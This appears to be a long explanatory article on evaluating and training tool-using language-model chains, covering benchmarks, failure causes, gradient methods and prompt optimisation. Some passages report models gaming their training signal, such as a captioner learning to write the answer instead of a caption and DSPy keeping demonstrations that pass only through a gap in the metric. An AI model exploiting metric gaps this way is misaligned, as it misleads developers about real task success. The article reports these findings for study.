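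In a sample of 50 plans per model, wrong inputs were the most common error for all three models (3 for GPT-4, 11 for GPT-3.5 and 13 for Code Llama). Missing tools were the least common (0, 2 and 4, respectively). Examples in the prompt partly made up for the difference between models. On everyday services, two examples raised Code Llama's score for tools from 71.55 to 92.33, while GPT-4 scored 97.23 without any.

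Longer plans were harder. The next table gives the percentage of GPT-4's plans that matched the reference exactly in both tools and links.

| Tools in the reference plan | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.16 |
| 2 | 84.53 |
| 3 | 60.39 |
| 5 | 41.58 |
| 8 | 25.00 |
| 10 | 31.25 |

Only 64 requests needed ten tools, so the rise at the end is probably chance. Planning gets worse somewhat more slowly than the table suggests, because a long request often has more than one good plan and a long reference plan is more likely to contain a mistake.

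### Why a good plan can still fail

TaskBench doesn't run any tools. It couldn't run the everyday services, because Shen and colleagues wrote only descriptions of them. In *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, a University of Washington study, Winston and Just analyse the published results of the systems Chameleon and Gorilla and show how much a test can miss by not running tools.

Gorilla is a language model fine-tuned to write calls to machine learning models. Its test counts a call as correct if the chosen model exists and belongs to the right field, such as audio classification. Winston and Just took 30 answers that had passed this test and tried to run their example code. All 30 named a suitable model, though two of the models were no longer available. None of the programs ran as written. Eleven ran after trivial repairs, such as filling in a real file path, and only four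 did what the user wanted. These results are good evidence that choosing a suitable tool doesn't guarantee a working result. They aren't a fair measure of Gorilla's skill, because its training covered the call and not the code around it.

Chameleon runs its tools, including on questions with pictures, so its results can reveal faults that a planning test would miss. Winston and Just examined a tenth of its wrong answers and found that some plans left out a necessary tool. In other cases a tool gave a wrong result, such as an inaccurate description of a picture from the captioner. They also found a subtle bug in the tools that write and run programs.

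A third group of questions needed a tool that Chameleon didn't have. In social science, its accuracy fell as the school grade rose, apparently because the higher grades have more questions about a country highlighted on a map that has no text. Chameleon probably couldn't solve those with any plan made from its thirteen tools.

Winston and Just also report that 28% of Chameleon's correct answers came from a rule that picks the first option when the tools produce no valid answer. That would make its published scores much less impressive, but the figure is hard to believe for ScienceQA. Chameleon answered 3,670 of the 4,241 questions correctly, so the rule would have supplied about 1,030 correct answers. Even if all 571 wrong answers came from the rule, it would have been right 64% of the time, far more often than a random guess. The count may include answers that the tools found but wrote in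 an unexpected format. Winston and Just are still right that such a rule can hide failures, and that a system might do better to give no answer than to guess.

### Tests with real servers

Later tests use working tools, many of them through the Model Context Protocol. The largest, *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), comes from the AI data company Scale AI and contains 1,000 tasks that people wrote for 36 real servers with 220 tools. For each task, the model receives 6 to 37 tools and needs about four of them on average. The request doesn't name any tools.

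Another language model compares the final answer with a list of facts it should contain. Each fact scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and the tested model passes the task if its average is at least 0.75. It can take any route to the answer, so it doesn't lose points for a good plan that differs from the reference.

In one task, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, along with the date and location of their own most engaging campaign. The campaign data is in Notion, a note-taking program, and three campaigns tie for first. GLM 4.5, a Chinese open model, found the paper but looked for the campaigns in a different data store. It told the user it couldn't find any campaign data, and it scored 0.4. GPT-5 found all three campaigns and passed.

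Scale AI's public ranking gives these pass rates for some of the best models. The margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain.

| Model | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8 |

Progress has been fast. In an earlier ranking from Scale AI, GPT-4o scored 7.2% and the leader, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62.3%. Some of the increase since then comes from changes to the test in April 2026, when Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors and allowed up to 100 tool calls per task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.8% under the new rules.

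A pass also doesn't mean the answer is complete. When Bandi and colleagues raised the passing threshold from 0.75 to 0.9, the first Muse Spark's pass rate dropped from 82.2% to 71.2% and GPT-5.5's from 75.3% to 56.4%.

Models score lower on Toolathlon, where they have to change things as well as find them. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents 108 tasks for 32 applications with 604 tools. In one, the model searches a teacher's email for homework, downloads and runs each student's latest Python program, and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software. For each task, a script checks the final state of the software, and there is no partial credit. Tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, and the requests are often vague about details that the model can find for itself.

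In October 2025 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of these tasks. LLM Stats now lists a top score of 59.9%, from Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models may well do better, but Toolathlon is clearly harder than MCP-Atlas.

Li and colleagues also ran every model three times, which gives the most direct evidence on reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 51.9% of the tasks at least once but only 20.4% all three times, so it was consistent on about two in five of the tasks it could solve. Someone who needs grades entered correctly every week would care more about the 20.4% figure.

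### What still goes wrong

Bandi and colleagues had a language model assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures by 20 models on MCP-Atlas. Problems with calling tools made up 36.7% of the failures, and problems of understanding and reasoning made up the other 63.3%. The most common of these reasoning and understanding problems was stopping too early (18.7% of all failures).

The next table sorts the causes into five broader kinds of failure, with examples from MCP-Atlas and Chameleon. The last column gives the total for the matching causes in MCP-Atlas.

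| Failure | Example | Share of MCP-Atlas failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decomposition | The model answers one half of a two-part question and stops | 33.8 |
| Wrong tool, or none | GLM 4.5 searches the wrong data store for the campaigns | 19.5 |
| Wrong argument | A database query uses `revenue`, but the column is `Revenue_USD` | 6.9 |
| Faulty output accepted | Chameleon bases its answer on a wrong caption | No category |
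| Result misread | A tool returns ten records and the model reads the wrong row | 19.6 |

(The remaining 20.2% includes made-up facts, faulty logic, ignored conditions and failure to recover from a tool's error message.)

MCP-Atlas has no category for failures caused by faulty tool output. The language model that classifies the failures must choose one of eleven causes, all of which are errors by the model under test. If a server returned a plausible but wrong number, the failure would still count as the model's mistake. The finding that most failures are problems of reasoning is therefore partly a result of the categories, and it doesn't measure how often the tools were at fault.

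The causes of failure also seem to change with newer models. Early stopping accounted for 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures but 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's, while the share from combining correct results wrongly rose from 8.7% to 25.0%. Bandi and colleagues conclude that the newest models continue to the end of a task but make mistakes with the results they have collected. This is plausible, because a model that stops halfway has fewer chances to combine results wrongly.

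However, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 have almost the same pattern of failures as Claude Opus 4.7, even though three different companies made these models. On five of the eleven causes, all three fall outside the range of the other 17 models. A change in how the failures were labelled could explain this as easily as a real change in the models. The pass rates don't show which explanation is right, since Opus 4.7 scored only 2.3 points higher than Opus 4.6.

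### Which failures a better language model removes

Better language models have largely stopped making the most basic errors. Gorilla sometimes invented tools by adding words from the request to a real tool's name. For a picture of a bedroom, it called a nonexistent version of ControlNet whose name ended in "bedroom". In Toolathlon, the leading models rarely used a wrong tool name. On MCP-Atlas, failing to call any tool is also mostly a problem of weaker or older models. It made up 40.1% of the failures of o3 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and 3.0% of GPT-5.4's, but 13.0% of the newer GPT-5.5's.

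More reasoning doesn't always help. On Toolathlon, GPT-5 scored 30.6% at its normal setting and 29.0% when it reasoned longer, a difference small enough to be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that in these tasks, looking for new information matters more than thinking longer about what the model already has.

Wrong arguments can come from the language model or from the tool's description. If the description gives the column name as `Revenue_USD`, a better model will probably use it. If it doesn't, the model has to look up the name or guess. An error message can help if it shows what input the tool requires. Li and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a model's calls caused errors and how many tasks it completed, although most models did worse on runs with an error.

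Long tool outputs are another shared problem. About 15% to 35% of runs on Toolathlon included an output too long to handle normally, such as the full contents of a database, and most models succeeded less often on those runs. A better model might request less data, but only if the tool can return part of it.

A wrong result without an error message is harder to deal with. A stronger language model may detect that a caption doesn't fit the question, but it can check the caption only if it has another way to examine the picture. Otherwise, it has to rely on the caption or decline to answer, and developers have to replace the captioner or add a tool that can read maps. Winston and Just also recommend testing the whole system repeatedly, because tools and their documentation change.

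## Why can the whole chain not simply be trained like one network?

When a tool chain gives a wrong answer, a developer has to find the faulty part and repair or replace it. A single neural network doesn't need that search, because training calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights together. The calculation traces small changes through the whole network, but most links in a tool chain don't allow small changes.

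### How one network learns

Take a network with two layers and only one weight in each. The first layer multiplies the input x by w₁, and the second multiplies the result by w₂:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

If x is 2, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, then h is 6 and the output y is 3. Suppose the right answer is 5. The loss, which measures the error, is L = (y − 5)² = 4.

Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. For w₁, the chain rule of calculus multiplies the derivatives of all the steps between w₁ and the loss:

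∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w₁ = −4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4

For w₂ the product is −4 × 6 = −24. Both derivatives are negative, so increasing either weight reduces the loss. If training increases each weight by 0.01 times the size of its derivative, w₁ becomes 3.04, w₂ becomes 0.74, and the output rises from 3 to about 4.5.

Backpropagation does this calculation for a whole network. It starts at the loss and works backwards, reusing the products it has already computed, so one pass gives a derivative for every weight. Together, these derivatives are the gradient. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, explain that backpropagation is enough by itself only if the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights, with no random choices or sudden jumps along the way.

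### Where a tool chain breaks the rule

A chain with a planner and two tools is also a series of functions, each using the result of the one before:

z ~ π_θ(z | x)

y₁ = T₁(x, z)

y₂ = T₂(y₁, z)

R = r(y₂)

Here x is the request and π_θ is the planner, a language model with weights θ that assigns a probability to every possible plan. The system draws one plan, z. T₁ might be a captioner and T₂ a program that calculates something from the caption. R is the final-outcome reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

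Training the captioner by backpropagation requires ∂y₂/∂y₁, the effect of a tiny change in the caption on the program's output. But captions are discrete, with nothing between "three muffins" and "four muffins". The captioner's weights are continuous, and a small change to them might raise the probability of "four" from 0.30 to 0.31. If the captioner always outputs the most likely word and that word is still "three", the caption and the final answer stay the same. The derivative of the answer with respect to the weights is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the answer jumps where the word changes, so the derivative does not show how to adjust the weights.

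A search engine has the same problem with its query, and its code runs on another company's servers. Division has a derivative, but changing one character of a Python program that divides 8 by 2 is more likely to crash it than to change the answer slightly.

Access is a separate obstacle. OpenAI never released the weights of the models that planned for HuggingGPT and Chameleon, so outside researchers couldn't have calculated a gradient for them even if every link had been continuous. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, list more practical reasons why companies often can't train their models jointly. The models may run in incompatible software, have training data in different data centres, or need updating at very different intervals. One model may also serve thousands of others, which makes it hard to decide whose errors should count most. (An object detector on Hugging Face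 is in that position, since HuggingGPT is only one of its users.)

### Three meanings of "end to end"

Researchers use "end to end" for at least three kinds of training, so whether a tool chain can be trained end to end depends on which kind they mean.

In this article, full backpropagation means end-to-end training in the strictest sense, where gradients pass through every part, as in the two-layer network. It requires continuous links between the parts and access to the weights of every part that a gradient crosses.

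Joint tuning is looser. It adjusts all the parts according to the final outcome, but without derivatives through the links between them. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, define the goal as the highest average score over a set of training requests, and the adjustable settings can include prompts as well as weights. (With prompts, a language model's written criticism can take the place of a gradient.)

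*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025) gives one way to do this with weights. Suppose a language model writes a prompt y for a request x, and an image generator turns y into a picture z. The probability of getting both is

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) × p(z | y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each model. Training can then make preferred results more likely by differentiating each term within its own model, without differentiating through the text passed between models. *Optimas* (2025) instead learns a separate reward for each part, designed to rise when the final result improves, so the whole system doesn't have to run for every adjustment.

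Planner-only tuning uses the final outcome to adjust the planner and leaves the tools frozen. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, works this way. Planner-only tuning is the easiest of the three approaches to apply to a system like HuggingGPT, because the tools can be anything.

### A gradient that needs no derivative of the tools

Planner-only tuning works because the planner's probabilities are continuous even though its plans are not. If R(z) is the average reward from running plan z, the planner's expected reward is

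J(θ) = Σ_z π_θ(z | x) R(z)

A small change in θ changes the probability of each plan, but not what happens when the system runs it. The gradient is therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ_z R(z) ∇π_θ(z | x)

This sum covers every possible plan, far too many to run. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so π ∇log π can replace ∇π:

∇J(θ) = Σ_z π_θ(z | x) R(z) ∇log π_θ(z | x) = E[R(z) ∇log π_θ(z | x)]

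This is the score-function gradient. The last expression is an average over plans drawn from the planner, so the system can estimate it from a sample of plans. It draws a plan, runs it, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the plan's log-probability. As Schulman and colleagues point out, the formula needs only the value of the reward, so it still holds when the plans are discrete or the reward is discontinuous.

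For example, suppose a planner has only two plans for questions about advertisements. Plan A calls a text detector and succeeds 80% of the time, while plan B skips it and succeeds 40% of the time. A single weight θ sets the probability of A through the usual S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−θ), and starts at 0, which makes both plans equally likely. At that point ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the gradient is

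0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.1

It is positive, so training makes A more likely, without any information about how the text detector works.

A single run is a much poorer guide than the average over many runs. A success with plan B pushes the planner towards B, but a failure has no effect because the reward is zero. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of 0.6, so that a failure pushes the planner away from the plan that led to it. This leaves the average gradient at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation of a single run's estimate from 0.37 to 0.22. That is still more than twice the gradient, and the noise often grows with the number of choices in a plan.

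The formula has two other limits. It adjusts only θ, so the tools themselves don't improve. If the text detector can't read curved lettering, the planner may learn to avoid it for such pictures, but training won't improve the detector. The formula also requires access to the planner's weights to calculate ∇log π. Chameleon used GPT-4 as its planner, so OpenAI could do this calculation but outside researchers could not.

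The derivation applies to more than planners, though. A captioner also assigns probabilities to texts, so anyone who has its weights can train it with the same formula.

### Which of the four steps failed?

If each step in a four-step chain works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a chain whose steps each work 99% of the time, which is more likely to fail than succeed once it reaches 69 steps. Small improvements to each step are therefore valuable, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% moves that threshold from 69 steps to 139.

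In practice, the steps do not fail independently. If all four fail on the same hard questions, the chain still works 90% of the time, but if they always fail on different questions, it works only 60% of the time. Some systems also recover from mistakes, though *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely noticed their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independence as a useful starting assumption rather than a confirmed law, and finds that long runs tend to either go well or go badly off course.

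The reward for a failed run is 0, whichever step was at fault. In the independent case, each step still worked in about 71% of the failed runs, so a training method that penalises all four steps equally penalises each one wrongly in most of them. Backpropagation doesn't have this problem, because it calculates a separate derivative for each weight.

The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve credit or blame. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) reviews 56 methods for solving this problem in language models. Simple methods give every token in a run the same credit. The errors partly cancel over many runs, because a good step appears in more successes than a bad one, but they cancel more slowly as runs get longer. Zhang reports that current agents run for 10 to more than 100 rounds. In such runs, one wrong call in the third round can cause dozens of correct calls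 to receive the same penalty.

A more direct way to estimate a step's effect is to return to the moment before it, try another action, and finish both runs under the same rules. The average difference in reward is a fair estimate of that effect. This is easy with a captioner, which can process the picture again, but much harder when a step has sent an email or bought a ticket.

Records of past runs may not settle the matter either. Suppose software sends each request to one of two search engines, according to a setting that the log doesn't record, and every run succeeds. Perhaps the first engine would have handled all the requests and the second only the ones it got, or perhaps the reverse is true. The log would look the same in both cases, and Zhang proves that no method could tell from such a log whether choosing the first engine helps or hurts.

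Language models are also not very good at finding the faulty step by reading a record. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 systems in which several language models work together. Their best method for finding the model at fault was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for the exact step was 14.2%. Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the same collection. The best result was 52.4% for short records, with nine steps on average, and 39.3% for long ones, with 29 steps. (The second figure is 11 out of 28 records, so the ranking of the models means little.)

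Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers of small open models. With a model of 7 billion weights, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short records, while the best of three prompts found it in 14.3%. They conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. They may be right, but only the classifiers were trained on labelled failures, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of that training.

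### How many runs a comparison takes

Without a gradient, a developer can still change one part and check whether the chain gets better. But because each run yields only a success or a failure, small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose the old chain succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%. The usual formula for the number of runs needed of each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

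The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when the chains are equally good to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A request like the one about the boy's photograph can take eight calls to ChatGPT, so judging a single change with 385 runs of each chain could take over 6,000 calls.

Ten points is a large improvement. Detecting a change from 50% to 52%, about the size of many gains in this field, takes about 9,800 runs of each chain by the same formula. Testing both chains on the same questions reduces this number if they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Training with the score-function gradient doesn't require settling each comparison before the next update, but it uses the same noisy successes and failures.

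### A better caption and a worse answer

Improving a part by its own standard can also make the whole chain worse. Suppose a photograph of a market stall includes a sign reading "4 for $2", and the user wants the price of 12 apples. The old captioner writes "apples sign 4 for $2", which is clumsy but lets the next step calculate $6. A new captioner writes "ripe red apples in a wooden crate at an outdoor market". Traditional caption scores measure how many words and phrases a caption shares with captions written by people, who may well leave out the sign. The new captioner scores higher, but the chain can no longer answer the question.

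Wu, Guo and colleagues call this a self-defeating improvement, but only if the result is still worse after the later models have been retrained. Retraining couldn't help in the apple example, because the price is no longer in the text. In another example they give, an image model gets better at separating cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which makes its output useless to a later model that identifies breeds.

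*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports real cases where correcting one part of an image-captioning system made the caption worse. In this system, a detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model writes candidate captions from those words without access to the picture, and a ranker chooses one. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse because the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability and wrote about a person instead.

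More recent captioners also leave out a lot. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images and had a language model answer them from captions alone. Compared with answering from the images themselves, scores fell by 9.2% to 16.4% for strong commercial models and by 11% to 32.4% for open models. Two models that scored about one point apart with the images could differ by up to 32% with captions, so a model's skill at interpreting images is a poor guide to how useful its captions will be. These captions were general descriptions, and a captioner that receives the question might lose less, but Chameleon's doesn't receive it.

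The score-function approach can train a captioner to keep the information the next step needs. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion weights write several captions for each question. A separate frozen language model answered from each caption, and the captioner got a reward when the answer was right. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 50.5% to 53.2%.

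The captioner also learned to solve the problem itself and write the solution instead of a caption. Gou and colleagues added a small penalty for this. *Seeing with You* (2026) describes a similar method that gives no reward for captions that reveal the answer. Training with a stronger reasoner gave a worse result, 51.3%. Gou and colleagues suspect that the stronger reasoner could answer from short captions, so the captioner was rewarded even when it left out details. The final outcome is therefore an imperfect measure of one part's quality, because a strong second part can make up for the first one's faults.

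The trained captioner still improved results when paired with other reasoners. Because the two models communicate in text, the reasoner remained replaceable after this form of training.

### Networks made of modules

Before language models could plan, researchers built chains they could train almost like one network. In *Neural Module Networks* (2015), the parts are small neural networks that mostly pass each other attention maps instead of text. An attention map is a grid of numbers that shows how relevant each region of a picture is.

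*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) added a planner that learns to arrange the modules. To count the objects the same size as a certain ball, it might produce `count(relocate(find()))`. `find` highlights the ball, `relocate` moves the highlighting to other objects of that size, and `count` turns the highlighting into a number. Making a highlighted region slightly brighter changes the output slightly, so gradients can pass through all three modules.

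The arrangement of modules, or layout, is still a discrete choice, so the full gradient has two terms:

∇L = E[L(l) ∇log p(l | q) + ∇L(l)]

Here l is the layout, q is the question and L is the loss on the final answer. The first term is the score-function gradient for the planner, and the second is ordinary backpropagation through the modules.

Hu and colleagues tested this on CLEVR, a set of 853,554 questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Training everything from scratch gave 69.0% accuracy. Training the planner to imitate expert layouts, while the modules learned from the answers, gave 78.9%. When they let the planner search for better layouts and trained everything together, accuracy rose to 83.7%. In one case the planner learned to work around a fault in another module, which no frozen planner can do. It added a module that removed stray highlighting from the background,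 and this corrected the answer.

The benefit was much smaller on a dataset of real photographs, where the last stage raised accuracy only from 64.2% to 64.9%.

Joint training also required a lot of preparation. Hu and colleagues designed the modules for it, and every module had to use the same kind of map. The expert layouts came from programs supplied with the CLEVR questions, and ordinary questions don't come with such programs. Lu and colleagues say Chameleon avoids the need for such expensive examples.

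*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) replaced the discrete choice of module with a weighted blend of every module's output. The planner sets the weights at each step, and the whole network can be trained by backpropagation. Even a slightly less accurate variant reached 90.0% on CLEVR without expert layouts and 94.8% with them. Blending works for attention maps, but there is no sensible way to average the results of a web search and a Python program. Even if there were, the system would have to run every tool at every step.

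### If every part were good enough

One could object that better parts would make joint training unnecessary. If the captions left nothing out and the program never failed, there would be no need to adjust the chain as a whole.

Nushi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They paid people to correct the output of each part of the captioning system on 1,000 images and measured how many final captions were satisfactory.

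| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Ranker | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and correcting everything gained 29.1, so most of the improvement could have come from fixing the parts one by one, despite cases like the teddy bear. Gou and colleagues' results also support this. Passing the picture model's output to a stronger reasoner, without any training, raised accuracy by 5.5 points, about twice as much as later training the captioner on final outcomes. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a reasoner that never received the pictures answered over 75% of questions correctly using captions from larger models.

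So the objection is right that better parts often help more than joint training. But the reliability each part needs rises quickly with the length of the chain. If failures are independent, a 95% success rate for the whole chain requires each part to work 98.7% of the time in a chain of four steps, and 99.7% in a chain of 20.

It is also hard to define "good enough" for a single part. The new captioner in the apple example is better by the usual measure but useless for the question. To find out that the price matters, someone has to check captions against final answers, which already means using the final outcome to improve a part, whether by hand or with a gradient. Some faults also come from how a system divides the work. Even with all three parts corrected, 13.1% of the captions in Nushi and colleagues' test were unsatisfactory. In one example, the detector's fixed vocabulary lacked the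 word "guitar", so the caption couldn't mention the guitar in the picture. Training the same three parts jointly wouldn't have added the word either.

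## Can prompts be optimised against the final result while the models stay frozen?

Anyone who can call a language model can change its prompt, even if another company holds the weights. Prompt optimisation automates this. Software runs the whole chain on some examples, scores the final results and searches for prompt text that raises the average score. The aim is

Π* = argmax_Π E[μ(Φ(x; Π))]

where x is a request, Φ is the chain, Π is the set of all its prompts and μ is the score for the final result. In practice there is also a limit on the number of rollouts (complete runs of the chain), because each one takes time and money.

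### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a chain has two tools, a search engine and a calculator. A language model uses one prompt to write the search query and another to write the calculation. A user asks for the population density of the island group that a certain village belongs to. The model searches for the village, finds that 2,000 people live there on 10 square kilometres, and uses the calculator to get 200 people per square kilometre. The correct answer for the island group is 300.

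The final score is 0, which doesn't show which step failed. A second language model, the critic, reads the record of the run and the right answer. It writes that the sum was correct for the numbers supplied, but that the query was about the wrong place. The software leaves the calculator prompt unchanged and adds a rule to the query prompt: if the question names one place but is about a larger one, search for the larger one. It then reruns the chain on this question and two others from the training set. All three answers are now right, up from one.

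This is weak evidence, since the critic had seen one of those questions when it wrote the rule. The next test uses 50 questions that were not used in the edit. The old prompt gets 27 right and the new one 33. The new prompt corrects nine answers but gets three wrong that the old one got right, perhaps because those questions really were about the village. The improvement could still be luck, because if the edit made no real difference, twelve changed answers would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

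The critic could also have attributed the error to the calculator prompt and added a reminder to check the units. The rerun would then have produced the same wrong answer, and the software would have dropped the edit. Testing edits protects against misattributed errors, but it uses up rollouts.

### DSPy: reusing the runs that worked

In *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a developer writes the chain as a short Python program instead of writing prompts. Each call to a language model is a module, and the developer declares only its inputs and outputs, for example `context, question -> search_query`. DSPy turns this declaration into a prompt. A program for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, has one module that writes search queries and another that writes the answer after two searches.

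The developer then supplies some training questions with their final answers, and a metric, such as whether the program's answer matches exactly. DSPy runs the program on these questions and records the input and output of every module. If the final answer passes, DSPy keeps the record, and each module's part of it can serve as a demonstration in that module's prompt. The query writer therefore gets examples of useful queries without anyone having to write them. DSPy then tries random selections of these demonstrations and keeps the one that scores best on validation questions. The whole process takes at most a few thousand runs.

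With GPT-3.5, the HotpotQA program answered 31.2% of 1,000 test questions correctly when its prompts contained randomly chosen questions and answers, and 39.6% with DSPy's demonstrations. Khattab and colleagues also tried a ReAct program, which chooses its searches one at a time. On development questions, it scored 33.0% with reasoning examples written by people and 31.0% with DSPy's demonstrations. The DSPy score rose to 39.0% after a second round, which took its demonstrations from the improved program.

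Selecting runs by their final answer is imperfect, because a run can succeed despite a useless step. For example, DSPy would have kept Chameleon's unnecessary web search about polar bears as a demonstration. Optimisation can also select demonstrations that pass because of gaps in the metric. One program was supposed to answer school maths problems without reasoning first, but the metric read only the last number in the answer, so demonstrations with reasoning written into the answer also passed. After two rounds, the program's score had risen from 24.0% to 64.7%. This was probably harmless, but the same thing can happen with a metric whose gaps matter more.

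Khattab and colleagues mostly searched over demonstrations. MIPROv2, a later optimiser for DSPy, also searches over instructions and uses the scores so far to choose the next combination to try. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran MIPROv2 with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations as a baseline for their own method.

### TextGrad: criticism in place of derivatives

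Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, imitate backpropagation in words. For a system that makes a prediction from a prompt and then evaluates it, they write

∂Evaluation/∂Prompt = ∇_LLM(Prompt, Prediction, ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction)

The symbol ∇_LLM stands for a request to a language model, not a derivative. In the first request, the model is given the prediction and its evaluation and asked how to improve the prediction. Its reply, a written criticism, takes the place of ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction. In the next request, the model is given the prompt, the prediction and this criticism and asked how to improve the prompt. One more call rewrites the prompt accordingly. In a longer chain, the criticism is passed back one link at a time, with at most one extra call per link.

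In the main experiment with prompts, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. Twelve rounds of three training questions each made 36 training runs, and a pass through the validation set after every round added about 1,200 more on the counting task. The score for counting objects rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy's demonstrations. Scores also rose on sorting words (76.7% to 79.8%) and school maths (72.9% to 81.1%), but there the method only tied with DSPy. Each of these tasks has only one prompt to improve, so the experiment is a weak test of passing criticism along a chain.

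Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor. Unlike a real gradient, written criticism has no size, and it may be wrong. But a critic can suggest a large, sensible change that a derivative could not, such as searching for a different place.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how far the likeness goes. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of hard questions and replaced the right answers in the training examples with wrong ones. Ordinary training on wrong answers should do serious damage, but here they found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three sets. The prompts didn't pick up the wrong answers either, even after 100 rounds on the same 30 questions. Melcer and colleagues think that the criticism mostly improves general things like the answer's format and the style of reasoning,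 for which the right answer hardly matters. (Their results varied a lot from run to run, and they could only have detected large effects reliably.)

One prompt improved because of a false rule. The task was a puzzle about who is lying, where the right answer is occasionally "unknown", but Claude gave that answer too often. A critic's feedback wrongly treated a puzzle with one undecidable character as having a definite solution, and the next prompt included the rule that these puzzles always have definite answers. The rule raised the score because "unknown" is rarely right.

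### GEPA: keeping a varied pool

GEPA, short for "Genetic-Pareto", also works with written criticism, but it keeps a pool of many versions of the chain's prompts. In each round it picks a version, runs it on three training examples and records every module's input and output. The scoring program adds text where it can, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the documents that the search should have found. A language model reads this and rewrites one module's prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same three examples, GEPA runs it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

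GEPA rewrites each module's prompt in turn, so it doesn't rely on the critic to identify which module caused a failure. If a module didn't cause the failure, editing its prompt will probably bring no improvement, and GEPA drops the edit.

"Pareto" refers to how GEPA picks a version from the pool. Suppose version A is best on validation questions 1 to 8, and version B only on questions 9 and 10. GEPA keeps both, since B may contain a useful idea, and picks A four times as often. A method that always continues from the best version would never return to B. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average score was 61.3% with GEPA's selection method, 54.9% when always continuing from the best version, and 48.8% with the original prompts.

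The prompts can become quite detailed. One grew from a single line asking for a search query to about a page. It includes almost the same rule as the island group example. If the first search finds a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

### Is it better than reinforcement learning?

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO runs the chain several times on each example and adjusts the model's weights to favour runs that score above the group's average. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. These are the test scores with Qwen3-8B.

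| Task | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several pages) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
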